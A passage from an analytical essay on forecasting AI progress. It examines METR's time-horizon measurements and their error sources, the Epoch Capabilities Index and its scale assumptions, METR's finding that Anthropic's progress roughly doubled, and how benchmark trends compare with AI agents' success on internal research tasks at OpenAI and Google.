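If METR's contractors are all twice as slow as the professionals a forecaster has in mind, both time horizons are twice as long as they should be, but their ratio and the doubling time stay the same. Switching from the geometric mean to the ordinary average also leaves the ratio and doubling time unchanged if it lengthens short and long tasks in the same proportion. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports Kwa on this point, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, including those that changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

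An error of that size still shifts the forecast date by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

Errors that affect only some of the models do not cancel out, but they affect the doubling time less when the trend covers a long period. For example, Kwa says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or 3 seconds. Using only GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, released seven years apart, the doubling time is 5.1 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 6.1 months if it was 3 seconds. The difference would be smaller in a trend fitted to many models.

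The recent acceleration covers a much shorter period and depends on the models whose time horizons are hardest to measure. Lee lists a time horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Opus 4.6 came out 14 months later. The table keeps o1 at 40 minutes and varies only the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Time horizon | Doubling time since o1 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published value | 12 hours | 3.4 months |
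| Reduced by 30% for errors in human times | 8.4 hours | 3.8 months |
| Without the published tasks | 7.2 hours | 4.1 months |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 5.3 hours | 4.7 months |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 66 hours | 2.1 months |

Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. The longer tasks that METR added in November help because the strongest models no longer pass nearly everything. But the human completion times for these tasks are a weak point. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that most of the longer tasks in the old suite had only estimates of how long humans take. If METR consistently overestimates the times for long tasks but not for short ones, progress will appear to accelerate even if it hasn't.

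METR could also be underestimating the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who timed the easy tasks would have. The times recorded for the long tasks would then be too short. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

Only a very large error could explain the whole acceleration. The time horizon rose from o1's 40 minutes to a working week of 40 hours in the 21 months before GPT-6 Astra's release. That is a factor of 60, or one doubling about every 3.6 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only 5.3 hours. To account for the difference, METR would have to be overestimating the length of its longest tasks by a factor of 7.5, relative to tasks of less than an hour. Individual estimates are usually within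 a factor of 4, and some of their errors should average out, so AI progress on this kind of task has probably sped up.

A smaller error is quite plausible and would still matter. If tasks that METR counts as 40 hours really take people 17, the doubling time since o1 is 4.5 months instead of 3.6, and any forecast starts from a lower time horizon. Together, these changes move the projected date at which AI can do tasks that take people a working year (2,000 hours) from 20 months after GPT-6 Astra's release to 31.

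## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a trend without a natural unit

To extend its series, METR has to write longer tasks and time people on them. Epoch AI instead combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks, some from its own tests and some from other sources, into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers more kinds of task than METR's suite, and it can continue after models reach the top of any one benchmark. But its points have no meaning by themselves. The record ECI score at the start of 2026 was 154, which doesn't describe anything as easy to picture as a task that takes 5 hours.

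### From benchmark scores to one number

Epoch AI uses a form of item response theory, the statistical method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The method assumes that a result depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the question. Epoch AI treats each AI model as a test-taker and each whole benchmark as a single question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives the formula:

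score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the gap between them into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. It is high if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small improvement then lets a model solve many more of them.

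Turning the formula around gives the gap that a score implies:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose two models score 20% and 80% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Their odds of success are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. The natural logarithms of those odds are −1.39 and 1.39, so the second model is 2.77 units more capable. If the slope were 2, the same scores would imply a gap of 1.39 units.

The method can also compare models that never took the same test. Both benchmarks in this example have a slope of 1.

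| Model | Capability | Score on easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Y | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Z | 4 | 98% | 50% |

If researchers tested X only on the easy benchmark, Z only on the hard one, and Y on both, they could still work out that Z is 4 units above X by comparing each with Y. In practice they don't know the difficulties and slopes beforehand either, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores. The first published version used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

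The data don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale and scores about 150 on the rescaled index that Epoch AI publishes. Choosing a scale is no more of a problem here than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it doesn't affect whether one year's progress was larger than another's.

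A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The researchers read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models had scored well yet.

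### A straight line, then a steeper one

In the original data, the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fitting procedure does not use dates or computing power, so it does not force the leading models onto a straight line over time.

Extending the line gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, but it's hard to say what a model with that score could do. The researchers describe it as three more jumps of the size from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and admit that people's intuitions about such jumps are vague. They also convert capability into METR's time horizon:

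time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that could be checked. It converts the forecast for October 2028 to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Those weeks appear to have 168 hours each, since the formula gives 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4 and 2,800 for 4.5. In METR's terms, either figure is at least most of a working year. A small error in the capability score has a large effect, because a difference of 0.1 changes the time horizon by 45%.

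Using data up to late 2025, Epoch AI later found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of models that reason before they answer and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

A forecast depends on whether it uses the rate from before or after the bend. At the recent rate that Cotra used, 15.5 points a year, a rise from 154 to 185 takes two years. If that rate is 90% faster than the old one, the old rate was about 8 points a year, and the same rise would take almost four years. Individual scores are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 in November 2025, has a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate.

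### What the logistic curve adds to the data

Lewis objects that the logistic curve, not the data, determines the size of each step on the index. IQ has the same problem. Test designers rank everyone's results and spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in one year and from 50% to 80% in the next. The table shows the capability gains under three S-shaped curves, each with a slope of 1. The second curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), reaches 100% more abruptly than the logistic curve, and the third, e^(−e^(−x)), leaves 0% more abruptly.

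| Assumed curve | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.39 | steady |
| 1 − e^(−e^x) | 1.13 | 0.84 | slowing down |
| e^(−e^(−x)) | 0.84 | 1.13 | speeding up |

All three curves rank the models in the same order. To choose among them, a researcher would need to know how capability translates into scores, which the index is supposed to reveal.

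Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the broad picture, since the scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. The distortions should also partly cancel over a long series, because each new benchmark starts near the bottom of its curve and ends near the top. Lewis is more worried that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models.

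If AI progress were slowing down while new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability, scores could still climb as fast as before. Item response theory can separate the two effects because it estimates each benchmark's slope along with each model's capability. But this requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this because the real curves are only roughly S-shaped and vary from benchmark to benchmark. Without the assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

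The Rasch model is a stricter version of the method in which every question has the same slope. One unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question, so ability is measured on a real interval scale. Epoch AI would need benchmarks with nearly equal slopes to use the Rasch model. Even then, the scale would measure only how well AI models answer benchmark questions.

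### Whether new benchmarks caused the acceleration

Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new reasoning models were especially good at these tasks. Lewis suggests that this change in the benchmarks could explain at least part of the apparent acceleration.

In a simplified example, models have only two abilities: knowledge, which rises by 1 unit every year, and reasoning, which rises by 2. If the benchmarks weight knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20%, the combined score rises by 1.2 units a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 1.8, so progress appears to accelerate by 50% even though neither ability is improving faster. Epoch AI's fitting procedure would not reproduce these numbers exactly, because it would attribute some of the difference to higher capability scores for the new models and some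 to steeper slopes for the new benchmarks.

Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep when the fitting procedure omits a penalty that holds slopes down. As he acknowledges, this fits his explanation but doesn't prove it. New benchmarks could instead have steeper slopes because their designers chose tasks of more similar difficulty.

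He makes a related argument about METR's time horizon. METR's suite consists mainly of two sets of tasks, very short ones from SWAA and longer ones from HCAST. HCAST tasks take many steps, so a slight improvement on each step becomes a large improvement on the whole task. If HCAST separates models more sharply than SWAA, AI that improves at a constant rate will seem to speed up when it moves from SWAA to HCAST. The leading models made that move at about the time the trend steepened.

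This would also explain why Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when Barry changed its failures on very short tasks to successes. A single logistic curve fitted to all the tasks has a slope between the gentle slope of the short tasks and the steep slope of the long ones. Without those failures, the curve can match the slope of the long tasks.

If Lewis is right about HCAST, AI may really have moved on to longer tasks faster, but because of how difficulty varies between the tasks, not because AI itself improved faster. This matters a great deal to anyone who extends the faster trend because they take the bend as a sign that AI research is speeding up.

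### Epoch AI's case for the index

Epoch AI has looked for the same acceleration in three other measures: METR's time horizon, a version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The first two showed it, but WeirdML did not. Lewis points out that the mix of benchmarks in the mathematics version also changed, since only one is from before 2024 and its slope is 30 to 40% lower than the others'. WeirdML is the only one of the three measures that doesn't combine separate benchmarks, so its steady trend somewhat supports his view, though it is only one benchmark.

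Epoch AI also compared several curve shapes, including one straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a single bend, a power law and an exponential. To decide whether a bend was justified, it used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, which helps avoid mistaking noise for a bend. The criterion can't distinguish a bend caused by a change in AI progress from one caused by the index's scale, because fitting any of these curves assumes that index points are the same size across the scale.

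According to Lewis, Epoch AI accepts that economic effects or other things people care about might not rise in proportion to the index. But it maintains that the index is linear in capability itself, or at least in how impressive models are, and that a change in its slope means progress has really sped up or slowed down. The straight line in the early data and the index's close relationship with the logarithm of the time horizon give this some support.

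That relationship is weaker support than it looks, because METR's formula is nearly the same as Epoch AI's. METR's formula for the chance of success can also be written as σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where h is the time horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. Here ln h corresponds to capability in Epoch AI's formula and ln t to difficulty.

Lewis shows that if time horizon in hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is less than a tenth of the progress since GPT-2. The logarithmic comparison seems far more sensible, which is a reason to prefer the index's scale to hours for judging capability, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability.

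Forecasters who only want to predict the index don't need each point on it to represent the same gain in capability. They can choose a scale on which past progress was regular, extend the line and check the forecast against later results. But if they trust the scale because past progress looked steady on it, they can't easily treat a later bend in the line as evidence that AI progress has changed, since the scale might equally have stopped fitting.

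### How much of the evidence is independent

If the index and the time horizon share a flaw, their agreement proves little, so the number of separate sources of evidence matters. Costa compiled public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to forecast when AI would pass certain milestones. Only seven of the systems had both a known amount of training compute and a METR time horizon, which the forecast required.

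More data of the usual kind would not fill this gap. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but METR had not published a time horizon for any of them. The 26 systems with time horizons were all closed, and companies disclose little about how they train such systems. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample, including all those from 2026.

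Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's records, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The records draw on 16 sources, but METR's share is so large that they are only as diverse as a set drawn equally from about two sources. Costa chose the systems by hand, so these percentages don't describe AI research as a whole, but they show how easily a forecaster can collect dozens of measurements that come mostly from one programme.

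Costa also compared the time horizons of the seven systems measured on both METR's old task suite and the one that replaced it in January 2026. Costa fitted a line through the logarithms of the old and new values. The slope would be 1 if the new suite had only multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, but it was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a trend that doubles every 7 months on the old suite would double every 5.8 months on the new one for the same AI models.

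The interval runs from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Costa calculates that with seven systems, a slope must differ from 1 by at least about 25% to be detected, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. The method also treats the old values as exact. Errors in them would usually lower the estimated slope, so the real difference could be larger.

METR's new task suite may well be better than the old one. It has 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, up from 14, though METR had actual human times for only 5 of them. But a forecaster who joins values from the two suites will mistake part of the change in tasks for faster progress. Epoch AI faces the same problem whenever it adds a benchmark. Its method is more careful than simply joining two series, but it depends on models that have been tested on both the old and new benchmarks.

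### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* made a claim that needs an interval scale. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

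The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope before then. The last column below shows how long two years of progress at the earlier rate would take at each new rate.

| Estimate | New rate divided by old rate | Time to repeat two years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 12.6 months |
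| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 16 to 8.6 months |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 22 to 8.3 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |

METR also considers other evidence in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the METR team.

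The confidence interval allows for scatter around the two lines. The range in the third row extends lower because it also allows for choices METR had to make, and some reasonable choices remove most of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other companies did, in which case the comparison with other companies could be the misleading one.

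The figure also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and METR got a higher number because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that the released models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

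Because the figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes, it stays the same if Anthropic moves the zero of its index or rescales all the points by the same factor. But it measures acceleration correctly only if every point represents the same amount of improvement. If each point gained since October 2025 represented just over half as much improvement as each earlier point, there would be no acceleration. If each later point represented more improvement than an earlier one, the acceleration would be larger than METR found.

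The same progress looks very different in hours. Suppose that the index is linear in the logarithm of the time horizon and that the old rate was two doublings a year. A time horizon of 1 hour would grow to 4 hours after a year at the old rate, a gain of 3 hours. After a second year at 1.9 times that rate, it would reach 56 hours, a gain of 52. Measured in hours, progress would be 17 times as fast in the second year, but it would have been 4 times as fast even if the doubling time had not changed. "Twice as fast" therefore describes progress measured by AECI, and the claim should be reported with METR's limitation to well-specified tasks.

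Infobae reports two further reservations from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the acceleration ratio. If a more typical rate for that period were 20% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR also guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. If the current rate is 1.9 times the old one, this estimate attributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9 to AI. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

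Employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. If half of the work on a project becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the whole project gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

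CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. A bigger model is one possible cause of a sudden jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Such a leap in size brings forward progress the company would have made later, and the company can't keep repeating it at the same pace. Todd thought a larger model was a more plausible explanation for that jump than AI making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

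In a reply to METR, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute is only a partial answer, because a company can also increase its inputs by hiring more researchers, running more experiments and paying for more AI agents.

The agents are hard to classify. Suppose Anthropic runs twice as many agents, each no better than before, and its research speeds up. One analyst could credit AI with the gain and another could credit the larger budget. Neither would be wrong, but their forecasts would differ. If each gain requires more spending, progress slows when the money or the chips run out. If better AI makes the same spending more productive, the faster research can produce still better AI, which speeds up research again.

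METR had data on staff numbers and spending on AI agents, but outsiders can't use it to settle the question. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

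The public can therefore debate the index but can't see some of the evidence behind the conclusion. METR says that this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to read it. An independent group with unusually good access still provides better evidence than a company's own announcement. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies that AI will be improving itself without human help within a year. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. If the pace holds at 1.9 times the old rate, another year would add about as much to AECI as two years used to. But we can't use the index to predict the date, because nobody knows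 what score a model needs before it can do AI research alone.

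## Benchmark trends against work inside companies

AI companies now hand much of their own research work to AI agents, so forecasters can check benchmark trends against tasks that someone needed done. At work, AI may manage much shorter tasks than on the benchmark (a difference in level) or improve more slowly (a difference in slope). Forecasters can correct for a difference in level fairly easily, but the error from a difference in slope grows the further ahead they forecast.

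### A trial with experienced developers

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that those projects needed, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

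The leading models of the time already had time horizons of 40 minutes or more on METR's benchmark. A time horizon describes what AI can do alone, while the trial timed people working with it, so these horizons are compatible with the slowdown. Kwa of METR notes that converting a time horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. The developers in the trial also knew their projects very well, so they were quick without help.

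METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up suggesting that more recent models do make developers materially faster. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 17%.

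Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much they get done. Both problems get worse as AI improves, which makes it hard to derive a trend from a series of such trials.

### What OpenAI and Google counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose over the period, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours.

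The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers March to October and reports how often agents finished tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

The rates differ greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds August-to-October figures for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

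With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in AI. If tasks were split evenly between monitoring and code for running models, agents would succeed at 52% of them. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would be 63%. OpenAI's September data show that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring and technical help, and agents are unusually good at both. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents successfully answered 72% of technical questions, and that OpenAI warns researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could also lower the success rate, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant that has done well.

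In September, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October its agents failed at about two thirds of tasks estimated to take 4 to 8 hours. Both can be true, because a system that can complete some tasks lasting days may still fail at most shorter ones.

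OpenAI's researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best agents for three months. However, the developers in METR's trial were also convinced that AI was helping them while it slowed them down.

Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period, so it shows a level and not a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it finds that AI is automating some components, with humans still involved.

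### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index are almost 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. He uses these figures to argue that popular AI forecasts are badly misleading.

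Those longer horizons are estimates based on a rule of thumb that five more points on the index double the 80% horizon. If the conversion is off by five points, the gap is twice or half as large. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment makes AI look better, so it didn't create the gap. Part of the adjustment may be unnecessary, because OpenAI's September analysis had already left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

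OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. METR's formula for the chance of success has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness β, so two success rates are enough to solve it. If tasks in OpenAI's two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric means of each group's upper and lower limits), the October rates of 46% and 35% give a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure.

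The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the two rates, though, because it lies far below the task lengths they cover. If the true rates were 48% and 33%, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes. If they were 44% and 37%, it would be less than 4 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 1.6 and 2.6 hours in both cases.

Naam's more serious claim is that AI at OpenAI is also improving much more slowly than the forecasts imply. He bases this on the change in the 80% horizon between June and October. Applying the same formula to OpenAI's March and October rates shows how much his result depends on choosing 80%.

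| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, the time horizon should therefore double every 3.7 months. On OpenAI's own work, the time horizon grew about that fast when measured at a 35% success rate, somewhat slower at 50%, and hardly at all at 80%, though the 80% estimate is too uncertain to rule out much faster growth.

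The success rate that matters depends on how people use AI. Someone who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds a third of the time, as long as checking takes much less time than doing the work. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs a success rate of 80% or more, and would have seen little progress toward it.

### How much of the gap is real

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that METR's contractors were new to each project. A researcher at OpenAI who knows the code may therefore be far faster. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such a researcher, a task it counts as 16 minutes could take one of METR's contractors almost 3 hours, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

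But OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, without saying whether that human already knows the project. If the classifier estimated the time for an average programmer, the correction would be much smaller. The correction also applies equally to every month's data, so it can't explain a difference in slope.

Ambiguous or impossible requests are another possible explanation. They lower success rates at every task length, and they reduce the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, if one request in ten is impossible, the 50% horizon falls to 8.6 hours and the 80% horizon to 32 minutes. If one in five is impossible, no AI can succeed more than 80% of the time, even on the shortest tasks.

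Impossible requests could explain why the 80% horizon grew so slowly while the others grew fast. Better AI raises success rates on the solvable requests but doesn't change the share that are impossible. Impossible requests can't explain the whole gap between the 80% horizon and the one Naam's conversion predicts, however. If three requests in ten had been impossible, OpenAI's October rates would still imply an 80% horizon of only 1.3 hours on the rest, about a seventh of the prediction. A tenfold correction for insiders' speed would close the remaining gap, but both the correction and the share of impossible requests would have to be near the generous end of their ranges.

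Excluding failures on ambiguous requests is also debatable. An experienced colleague who received a vague request would ask what it meant or work it out from knowing the project. If an agent does neither and builds the wrong thing, the person who made the request has to redo the work. Lee makes a similar point in his essay on measuring AI, where he says that in ordinary jobs goals often change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

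### A constant gap and a growing one

If the time horizon grows at the same rate on benchmarks and at work, even a very large gap causes only a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log2(gap)

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a hundredfold gap (6.6 doublings) is a delay of two years, and a 33-fold gap (five doublings) is a delay of 18 months. Naam accepts this reasoning, so his argument depends on growth being slower at work than on benchmarks.

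If the horizon grows more slowly on company work than on the benchmark, the gap between the two widens, and the delay before AI can do a task at work is longer for longer tasks. In the table below, the benchmark horizon starts at 8.8 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the horizon on company work starts at 16 minutes. On the benchmark, AI reaches tasks that take a working month (167 hours) in 1.3 years and tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) in 2.4 years.

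| Doubling time at work | Gap today | Gap in two years | Month-long tasks at work | Year-long tasks at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | 33-fold | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 5 months | 33-fold | 120-fold | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 19 months | 33-fold | 1,400-fold | 15 years | 20 years |

If AI's time horizon doubles as fast at work as on the benchmark, AI reaches month-long and year-long tasks at work a year and a half later than on the benchmark. If the horizon at work doubles every 5 months instead, the delay is 2.6 years for month-long tasks and 3 years for year-long ones. If it doubles every 19 months, the delays are about 13 and 18 years.

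The doubling times of 5 and 19 months, for 50% and 80% success, both come from OpenAI's success rates for March and October. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't support a forecast of 15 or 20 years or justify assuming that work inside companies follows the benchmark trend. Google's chart can help only when there is a later one to compare it with. METR judged that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

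### Do checkable tasks improve faster?

AI could plausibly improve faster on benchmarks than at work, because reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the result, and benchmarks usually need the same kind of check. Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise. To avoid overestimating how well AI does at real work, METR would in effect have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

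Some of METR's research supports the view that AI agents perform at a lower level in real work than on benchmarks. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole result than when a program applies a fixed test. For example, code can pass its tests and still be poorly documented or hard for others to maintain. In another study, METR found that software maintainers would reject many of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

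The evidence on the rate of improvement is weaker. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks by how messy they were, using features such as unclear instructions and changing conditions. AI did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones but improved at a similar rate on both. This is evidence against a growing gap between them, but even the messiest tasks in the suite were far less messy than most research projects.

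OpenAI's agents didn't consistently do better on work that can be checked automatically, either. A program can often test code, yet agents did much worse at writing code for running models than at communication, which is harder to score automatically. The communication tasks may have been easier or shorter. To isolate the effect of automatic checking, OpenAI would have to compare tasks of similar length and difficulty over several months.

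For its November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are closer to what a researcher does when choosing what to study or deciding whether an argument holds. They matter for forecasts of automated AI research because an AI that can write the code for an experiment but can't tell which experiments are worth running still needs someone to direct it. OpenAI reported that humans set its research priorities and that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote.

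Models have made some progress on judgement. METR rated models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Faisal, in his account of the same update, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

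Ratings like these are only ordinal, so nobody can fit a doubling time to them or compare their slope with that of the time horizon. METR could ask what share of AI-designed evaluations its researchers would adopt, which would give a number with a clear meaning, but that share is currently zero, so there is no trend to extend.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human graders are expensive and disagree with one another, and an AI's choice of research direction may take months or years to show results, by which time companies will have replaced that AI with newer models.

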